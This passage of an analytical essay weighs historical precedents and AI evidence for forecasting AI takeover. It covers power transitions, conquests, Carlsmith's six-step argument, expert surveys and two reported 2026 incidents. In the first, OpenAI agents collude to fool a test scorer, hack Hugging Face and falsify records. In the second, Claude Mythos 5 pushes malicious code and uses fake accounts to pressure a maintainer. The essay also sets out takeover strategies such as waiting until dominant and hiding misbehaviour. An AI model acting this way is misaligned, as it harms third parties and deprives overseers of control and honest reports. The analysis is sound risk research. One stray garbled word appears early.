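*IV. Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* calls the outcome of the first three disputes a complete diplomatic victory for the United States and says the British public hardly resented it. The naval agreement, which stopped the building of large warships for ten years and set ratios for the fleets, was more painful for Britain. Schake, in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, describes its terms as an American triumph. British officials already knew how dependent their country had become,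 because they had studied the问题 during the First World War and concluded that President Woodrow Wilson's government could force Britain to give in.

Schake attributes the peace to a growing sense of "sameness" between two liberal democracies, and she doubts that it will be repeated between the United States and China. Purdue's review *Safe Passage*, which shares its title with her book, quotes her prediction that without a comparable ideological appeal any future transfer of dominance "will require imposition by force".

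*Beyond Theoretical Determinism* finds this explanation unconvincing because Schake uses little evidence from British archives to show that shared values decided policy. Geography could explain the same events. The quarrels took place in the Americas, far from anywhere vital to Britain's survival, while Germany was building a fleet across the North Sea. Britain may have been willing to give ground on a border in South America because it had a more dangerous rival close to home.

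The two explanations imply different things about AI. If similarity kept the peace, then AI systems that shared human values might take on a larger role without conflict, although people would need better evidence of those values than an AI's fluent agreement with them. If distance kept the peace, the case offers much less hope, because people could not trade away control over humanity's future to protect something more important, as they could with a distant interest.

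### A peaceful handover to AI

Britain still governed itself throughout. The clearest sign of its reduced position came in 1956, when American financial pressure forced it to withdraw from Egypt, which it had invaded with France and Israel to regain the Suez Canal. Even then, British voters had chosen the government that had to withdraw, and they could choose the next one. The Soviet Union, one of MacDonald and Parent's declining powers, broke up in 1991, but people still governed the states that replaced it. In each of these transitions, power passed from some humans to others.

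A peaceful transfer to AI could end very differently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things people want. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to replace people. They would then have less reason to do what people want.

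States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to give those citizens a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Paying everyone an income out of those taxes might protect living standards, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

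Handing an institution's duties to AI resembles retrenchment, in which a declining power gives some of its duties to others to conserve its strength. Britain, for example, left much of the security of the western Atlantic to the United States Navy. An institution that relies on AI also saves money and effort, but like Britain, it gives its duties to the rising party, and Britain never regained its lead. MacDonald and Parent's other cases include several recoveries, which required a government and an economy that could still function independently.

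Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle even to obtain necessities. To show how a group can lose power without being conquered, they use an example from Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled politics in nearly every society. They seemed well placed to finance the new factories and railways and keep the profits. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, and in many countries this happened without a revolution.

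Millidge gives several reasons why industrialists who had started with little overtook the landed aristocrats. Factories and railways earned far higher returns than farmland. The aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that were hard to identify in advance and often needed little outside money. Investors also rarely know enough about a new business to capture all the value it creates. People who own today's companies and land might lose their position in an AI economy for the same reasons.

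Some commenters on Millidge's essay expect humans to do better. One noted that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, which suggests that a class can lose its dominance and keep its property. Others answered that this describes only the survivors, since most noble families have lost their land or their status. A stronger reply is that the industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would work for humans. One commenter argued that people who started with most of the capital would then probably keep most of it, even in competition with AI systems that had other aims, as long as nobody resorted to violence.

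The point about noble heirs concerns wealth rather than control. The British peerage kept many of its estates after 1911, when the House of Lords lost its power to permanently block legislation. People could likewise keep their property and legal rights while AI systems made the important decisions. The argument from obedient AI does address control, but Kulveit and colleagues dispute it. They argue that each system could follow its instructions correctly while competition among the systems' owners steadily removed people from the decisions.

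The aristocratic example, like the Chilean coup, is a single case chosen for its outcome. It may also understate the danger, because aristocrats could become industrialists and the new economy still depended on human workers, who used their importance to win votes and rights. People would have no comparable protection in an economy that did not need their labour.

Because AI could take over peacefully, the total probability of takeover is the chance that humans and AI come into open conflict and humans lose, plus the chance that they avoid conflict and humans lose control anyway. Suppose a forecaster thinks humans would lose 40% of open conflicts, close to the share of Allison's twelve wars that the rising power clearly won. The table shows the effect of replacing Allison's 75% rate of war with 15%, a figure within MacDonald and Parent's range. The chances of losing control in peacetime are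 purely illustrative.

| Chance of losing control without conflict | Takeover forecast if conflict is 75% likely | Takeover forecast if conflict is 15% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 43% | 49% |

The record of peaceful transitions halves the first forecast and slightly raises the second. Evidence that conflict is unlikely lowers the probability of takeover only if people are more likely to keep control in peace than in conflict. MacDonald and Parent's own reasoning gives some cause to doubt this, because they expect a rising power to wait until it is clearly dominant before it challenges anyone. An AI system with its own aims would have the same reason to wait, so a long period of cooperation could precede a takeover as easily as it could prevent one.

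## The case for using other kinds of historical precedent

In every transition described so far, the two sides were about equally intelligent. People who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans often look elsewhere for comparisons. Some ask what happened to other animals when humans arrived, or to the Aztecs when the Spanish arrived. Others treat AI as the latest in a long series of inventions, or ask how often revolutions have overthrown an established order.

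### Six alternatives to great powers

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected base rates for catastrophe from superhuman AI and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. He used six reference classes, none of which consists of wars or power transitions, though he says he has probably left some classes out. For each class, he estimated the chance of human extinction over fifty years, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control over the same period, or both.

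| Reference class | What he measured | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Extinctions and land use after humans, other primates or invasive mammals appeared | 0.5–6.7% | 0.01–6% |
| Known extinction threats | Risk from asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and similar dangers | Under 0.01% | – |
| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, assets and jobs | – | 20–29% |
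| Past inventions | How often inventions ended or transformed the world | 2.8–3.9% | 9–14% |
| AI systems so far | Fatal incidents, and work that AI could automate | 0.07–0.14% | 31–56% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 0.06–2.3% | – |

Each range in the table runs from the geometric mean of the estimates to their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, so the largest ones dominate it. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, which gives very small ones much more influence. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 0.1%.

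Freitas-Groff then averaged the estimates from these classes, giving the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, the next most to known extinction threats, and far less to the others. The averages were 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and 16% to 26% for the share of current human resources under AI control.

The 26% fifty-year figure is hard to reconcile with his other geometric means, which are 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for AI's eventual share. It should fall between them. Combining the four relevant classes with equal weights gives about 5%, and giving the species class extra weight, as he did, lowers the result further. The true figure may be 2.6%, with a misplaced decimal point. A smaller problem is that one of the averages behind the 16% is lower than every estimate it summarises.

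Control of resources is also broader than takeover, since it includes resources that AI systems manage on people's behalf. Answering a reader's question, Freitas-Groff said that his figures for AI control left room for human autonomy. He guessed, in "rough, nebulous terms", that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. In the document itself, he says only that the risk of a permanent loss of human power should lie between his figures for extinction and those for control.

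He considers the record of AI systems so far the least informative reference class for extinction. AI had been involved in a few dozen deadly incidents at most, and none of the curves he fitted to them passed a statistical test. He ranks product defects second least informative, because the estimate depends on what counts as a catastrophe. About 58% of car models are recalled within fifty years, while he puts the chance of dying from recalled meat at around two in ten billion.

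Governments and companies are a more interesting comparison. They combine many minds and can do things no individual could, so in a sense they are already superhuman. They also control much of the world's wealth. But they consist of people, so it is hard to separate what an organisation controls from what its members control.

### The arrival of a more capable species

Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival depends on human decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this comparison to explain why superintelligent AI might be dangerous. Freitas-Groff takes the comparison seriously because most arguments about the danger concern intelligence in general. If capable agents tend to gather resources whatever their goals, intelligent animals should have done so too, and researchers can check whether they did.

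Humans have certainly caused extinctions. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans reached them. However, the average rate depends on which species are grouped with humans. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is about 6%. Across some 450 species of primate, it is about 0.1%. He also included mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

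Averaging over primates makes sense if any advantage in intelligence is dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Perhaps the danger begins only above some threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. In that case, humans are the only relevant precedent and averaging in other primates understates the danger, because AI more capable than humans would also be above the threshold.

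The speed of humans' arrival also seems to matter. Humans killed off an estimated 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff likens this to the worry that AI might improve too fast for people to adapt.

The main objection is that the causes of past animal extinctions might not apply to AI. Humans drove animals to extinction through hunting, disease and habitat destruction. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways for a species to expand without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same. This assumes AI systems would disregard humans, which is much of what people disagree about. Humans will also design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence over their hunters.

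One reader suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species that competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and territory. Freitas-Groff found about eighteen such species, of which only the Neanderthals, or roughly 6%, seemed at all likely to have died out because of *Homo sapiens*. According to the research he found, climate change caused most of the other extinctions, and some groups merged with *Homo sapiens* by interbreeding. He thought the evidence was too unclear to include the comparison as a separate class.

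Extinction is also the wrong outcome to count when forecasting takeover. Gorillas have survived, but humans decide how much forest they keep. Most large land animals are in a similar position, so a forecaster who counted dependence on human decisions as takeover could get a takeover rate well above 50% from the same history. A sceptic could answer that gorillas never governed themselves as a species and so had no collective control to lose.

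Finally, estimates from the species class depend on how time is measured. Humans spread across the world over tens of thousands of years, but the forecast covers only fifty years. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to AI changing the world no faster than a biological species would, which makes the fifty-year effect close to zero for the cases based on humans and so halves the estimates from those cases. He gave the other half to measuring time by the amount of computation performed, so that fifty years of AI would cover all of human history.

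### Small forces that conquered large societies

Humans and mammoths could not negotiate or form alliances with each other. The Spanish and the Aztecs could, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, thinks their history shows that a small group can overpower a huge society without an enormous technological lead. He describes three conquests:

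- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. An uprising drove the Spanish out of the capital with heavy losses, but they returned with local allies and captured it in 1521.
- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him, and later killed him. The Spanish then ruled through puppets, although they needed another forty years to secure the whole region.
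- **Afonso de Albuquerque** set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing its main ports, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain these results. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He suggests that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for decades, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés. By analogy, an AI system that began with very few resources of its own might need only a moderate advantage in planning and persuasion to take over.

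Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected that disease was the main cause. Smallpox and other European diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas. They also killed an Inca emperor and his chosen heir, whose deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had some immunity to European diseases and Europeans did not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

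Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had reduced Aztec and Inca strength by 90%, the two societies would still have been about a thousand times stronger than the invaders. Barnett thought this underestimated the damage, because when most people in a society die, its chain of command may collapse, so it loses much more than 90% of its ability to fight. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen in periods of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject.

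Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection about disease is that Albuquerque won without the help of an epidemic. But Albuquerque mostly captured ports, and the region's large states survived. Kokotajlo notes one exception, the city-state of Malacca, which had a much bigger population and army than the Portuguese force. The conquests that most resemble an AI takeover are therefore those of Cortés and Pizarro, and disease played a large part in both.

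Local allies are a further complication. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the war was as much a revolt against the Aztecs as a Spanish invasion. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

This makes the conquest of Mexico a poor example of a tiny force defeating a huge one, but arguably a better precedent for AI. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who do not, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers of the winning side. The conquest also fits the great-power record, since challengers tended to lose when the states they threatened stood together, and the peoples of Mexico did not stand together.

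Kokotajlo denies that he picked three lucky successes. He says that they came from the same small region within a few decades, that the conquistadors had few failures, and that before he had heard of Albuquerque, he predicted he would find a third case. But some expeditions did fail. Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them are known to have reached Mexico. An estimate of how often small forces succeed would have to include all such expeditions, both failures and successes. Kokotajlo claims only that conquests by small forces are "occasionally possible", which his cases do support.

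### Past inventions

AI is an invention, so it belongs in this class more obviously than in any of the others. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that people might reasonably have feared would wipe out humanity, none of which did.

A record of no extinctions does not mean that the risk is zero. To turn it into a probability, Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for someone with no other information. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, it puts the chance that the next one will at

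1 / (2*n* + 2).

The answer depends on how one counts and which formula one uses. His fifty-year estimate is 5% if one counts nine broad categories of threatening invention, and 0.6% if one counts 81 individual inventions. A third method, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening, implied about seven past cases and a rate of 6%. Laplace's rule of succession, another common choice of formula, uses 1 / (*n* + 2), which gives 9% for the nine categories.

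The record is better at ruling out very high risks. If each of the nine categories of invention had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving them all. However, nobody would be alive to do this calculation if an invention had killed everyone, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than the 1% figure suggests.

The more basic objection is that earlier inventions could not make plans or resist attempts to switch them off. If AI systems can, then a history of false alarms about other technologies is a poor guide. A sceptic might reply that people have always had reasons to think the newest technology was different. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover, but it doesn't help us decide how far evidence about AI should raise that estimate.

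Freitas-Groff also estimated how often inventions transform the world. The rate was about 18% for inventions that seemed capable of it and 1% for historic inventions in general. He uses these rates as a stand-in for the share of resources that AI would control, though he admits that the two are quite different. The steam engine, for example, transformed society without controlling any of society's resources.

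### Revolutions and the usual spread of power

Barnett's own forecast starts from how power is normally distributed. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. He concludes that a single AI system, or a unified group of them, is unlikely to take control of the world, because other AI systems of similar strength would compete with it.

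He adds that even an AI system that could win a war might prefer to trade and work within the law, since war is expensive and risky. But revolutions do happen, and he accepts them as a reasonable reference class. He tentatively puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 10% in the next fifty years, and thinks it might be considerably higher in the very long run. He reached the 10% figure by judgement, without counting revolutions or calculating a rate from them.

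Several people who replied to Barnett disputed his choice of classes. One asked why he had left out the power of different biological species. This is a serious omission, because no person or country dominates the world as thoroughly as humans dominate other animals. Barnett's examples show how power spreads among parties of the same kind, which is useful for predicting competition between AI systems but of little use for predicting how power would be divided between AI systems and humans.

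Another reply was that AI systems could take control from humans while competing with one another, just as Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. Barnett answered that colonisers and colonised had separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AI systems would develop within human institutions and probably inherit their laws. People could then keep their property and many of their rights, although, as with the British peerage, that would not guarantee them any control.

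Others asked what "fifty years" would mean if AI systems thought and acted much faster than people. Suppose, for illustration, that successful revolutions happen at random about once every 200 years in a given society. The chance of at least one in fifty years is about 22%. If AI packed a thousand years' worth of decisions and disputes into the same period, the chance would rise to about 99%. Barnett doubted that events would speed up this much, because wars do not seem to have become more frequent as economic growth accelerated. His critics replied that past growth never made anyone think ten times faster, so the comparison is weak evidence about a world in which AI systems do.

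Barnett thought the strongest reply was that AI systems with an advantage over humans might act quickly because they expected to lose it soon, perhaps when people replaced them with newer models. People would also find it hard to negotiate a large and lasting transfer of power in so short a time. He agreed that this was a problem and suggested that institutions flexible enough to give AI systems legal rights would reduce it. He could not have identified this danger from any of the classes he started with, because the argument depends on how AI development works.

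### A catalogue of disasters

The economist James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) gathers historical examples of thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. His precedents for takeover include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, and the Manchu conquest of China, in which a Ming general let the invaders through the Great Wall to help him fight a rebel army. He also covers coups and trading companies that came to rule territory.

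One chapter concerns rulers who recruited powerful forces and lost control of them. These cases resemble the situation with AI more closely than invasions do, because companies and governments are choosing to give AI systems responsibility. The Praetorian Guard, which Augustus created to protect Roman emperors, later murdered an emperor and auctioned his throne. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from distant regions and trained them as slave soldiers, called Mamluks, who had no local ties and seemed completely dependent on the court. The Mamluks eventually took over the state.

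Miller says he aims to show that worries about AI follow patterns that have caused harm before, and it is fair to choose cases that went badly for that purpose. But estimating a base rate also requires cases that went well, which his list omits. For example, Swiss Guards have protected popes since 1506, and Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have served Britain since 1815, without either force trying to seize power. When a commenter pointed out the gap, Miller agreed that examples of successful defence would have strengthened the article.

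Only three of the nine armed forces in the chapter clearly replaced a ruler who had employed them: the Mamluks, the Anglo-Saxons in Britain and the Catalan Company in Athens. Among the others, Carthage defeated its rebellious mercenaries, an Ottoman sultan destroyed the Janissaries, and the Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 ended within a day or so. Three in nine is not a usable estimate of how often such forces take over, because Miller chose the cases to illustrate danger and nobody knows how many loyal forces a full count would include.

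*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on forecasting, argues that stories are good for explaining risks but bad for predicting them. Most stories are too specific to be likely, and they make the causes of events look simpler than they were. A catalogue like Miller's is still useful for finding weaknesses to guard against, such as letting one hired force control both the treasury and the palace. It can also refute the claim that nothing like a takeover has ever happened.

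### How much the choice of class matters

The highest extinction rate in Freitas-Groff's exercise is 67%, the share of megafauna genera (groups of related species) that died out after humans arrived. That is more than ten thousand times the average for asteroids, bioweapons and other known threats. Forecasters who agreed on the reference classes and their weights could still disagree about the risk of extinction, because the arithmetic mean is over a hundred times the geometric mean.

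Critics call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits it better. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from but still thinks comparing them is worthwhile, because it shows what a forecaster has to believe to reach a given number. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 50% has to rely mainly on the megafauna, or on evidence about AI that no historical class contains. Estimates between about 1% and the low double digits are compatible with a wide mix of classes.

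A forecaster could add great-power wars as a seventh class. The lower estimate of how often a rising power on Allison's list fought and won is 31%. Giving that figure a tenth of the total weight would raise the 16% average for AI control to only about 17%. Averaging a rate of military victory with a share of resources is crude, but the original figures already combine quantities that differ as much. The war record would change this forecast substantially only if the forecaster had a reason to prefer it to the other classes.

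## The case for forecasting from evidence about AI

People who hold the fourth view think evidence about AI is much more useful than precedent because researchers can run experiments on AI systems. They can put a system in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and compare what it does, whereas historians can't rerun the summer of 1914 with a smaller Russian army to see whether Germany still goes to war. Disagreements among experts give this view some support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts mainly by how fast they expect AI to improve and whether they think people could keep a superintelligent system under control, and the history of great powers provides little evidence about either.

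### A takeover in six steps

Forecasters need a way to combine separate pieces of evidence about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the path to catastrophe into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six probabilities.

The steps concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over humans.

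| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | What the war record could add |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Nothing |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | A little, if rival states race |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | Nothing |
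| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | A little, on how rivalry affects caution |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Something, on who wins a conflict |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | Nothing |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. Leaving out the last step, which concerns how bad a takeover would be, gives the probability of takeover itself, 5.4%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he warned readers not to take the exact number seriously. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

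The war record is most relevant to Carlsmith's fifth step, where humans and AI systems are already in conflict. The rising power clearly won five of the twelve wars on Allison's list, or 42%. Using that figure instead of Carlsmith's 40% would barely change his total, but the match is a coincidence, because the fifth step requires nearly everyone to lose power for good, whereas Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars recovered in less than two decades.

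Carlsmith reached his own figure by considering how an AI system might gain power and what could stop it. The system might hack into computers, make money, or pay and persuade people to work for it. But a system that outperforms any individual could still be weaker than a large organisation with good technology, including AI systems that remain under control. He also expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

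He doubts that these corrections would always work. For example, developers who punish a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Companies and governments might also keep using systems they know to be unsafe because their competitors do. He compares this to climate change, which scientists understood decades before governments did much about it.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's steps as claims that researchers can look for evidence on. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim on existing models, but they cannot test whether a conflict would end in permanent disempowerment. Direct evidence is therefore weakest on the fifth step, where history has the most to offer.

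### Whether the steps bias the answer

Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number. Carlsmith acknowledges that people hesitate to put any single step near 100%, so each extra step lowers the total. When people estimate a later step, they may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones have happened. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

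*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. A forecaster could instead ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a point where catastrophe is very unlikely. If safety depended on four separate achievements, each 80% likely once the earlier ones were achieved, the chance of achieving all four would be only 41%.

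Carlsmith rewrote his steps as good outcomes but kept the assumption that any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. The choice between the two framings depends on whether a single safeguard would be enough. Carlsmith's framing is reasonable if people could contain dangerous AI systems with the help of safe ones, but it understates the risk if one failure anywhere could undo every success elsewhere.

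Carlsmith has two doubts that come from the outside view. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it, which could distort his judgement. He tried to allow for both doubts in his estimates, so his detailed inside view includes some outside-view reasoning.

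### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a survey in May and June. One question asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

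| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the two later dates, the risk is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Forecasters of all kinds agreed that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before one this large occurred. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

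None of these figures is a forecast of takeover. Someone could use AI to design a disease that kills a billion people without any AI system gaining power, and a gradual takeover might kill nobody.

Another survey, from February 2026, asked about something closer to takeover. In it, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk research estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. These figures still combine takeover with extinction, and most of the respondents belong to the group whose influence Carlsmith worried about, people who chose this field because the danger concerned them.

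MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The survey covered 24 categories of AI risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate was 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, but it counted only disasters that would kill more than 800 million people. Most people would call much smaller disasters catastrophic, so averaging the two surveys would combine answers to different questions.

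### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, is a later journal version.

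Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics expected this around 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but over a much longer period.

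The two groups also started from different histories. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, which has often driven others extinct. Freitas-Groff gave that reference class the most weight in his priors. Two careful forecasters can thus start from history and reach figures more than a hundred times apart. Neither group started from the record of great-power wars.

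The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's. One commenter on the study thought their position required this, because anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point out that nothing like a takeover ever has. Another commenter replied that this may be true, but long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. The second commenter is right that an argument does not become more reliable because the case is harder to make. But all the years without a takeover were also years without highly capable AI, so they cannot show that such AI would be safe.

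The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Theory generally did not persuade the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations would affect their forecasts.

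### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know they were doing it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack developed. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in less than a week.

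The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that scored the test. One agent directed much of the work and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments. Others deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for clues. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to beat, so a much simpler cheat would have worked.

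The incident weakens Barnett's argument that competition between AI systems would prevent a takeover. These agents had separate tasks and no instructions to cooperate, yet within hours they were working together. However, they were all trying to pass the same test, and one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. Systems built by rival companies for different purposes might not cooperate as readily.

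This was still far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR's account contains no sign that they sought lasting power over anyone. Their activity fell as their runs ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to falsify records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained fake outputs, all of them small tests that were easy to notice. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material.

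Carlsmith had predicted incidents of this kind, which he called "warning shots". His examples included AI agents that break out of contained environments or gain unauthorised access to resources. He thought such incidents would be important evidence about how well developers could control more powerful systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and says it might be the last. Carlsmith explains that warnings could stop even if the danger remained, because more capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, and would avoid those. A forecaster who only counted incidents each year could then conclude that AI systems were behaving better when they had become better at hiding misbehaviour.

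### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident happened the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Its staff asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had left the internet connected and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

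In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alert from their monitoring system and then stopped all related tests.

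The institute could then recreate the situation to find out why it happened, which historians cannot do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

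These experiments bear on Carlsmith's third step, the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. A developer could ask Mythos 5 whether an attack would be harmful, get the right answer, and still have a model that attacked. That is a reason to raise the estimate for the third step, but it is not much evidence about the fifth, because the model was trying to complete an assigned exercise and humans stopped it.

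Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from people losing the ability to shape the world as they want. They observe that writers often assume the first leads to the second without explaining how. In both July incidents, people briefly lost control of AI systems but kept control of everything else.

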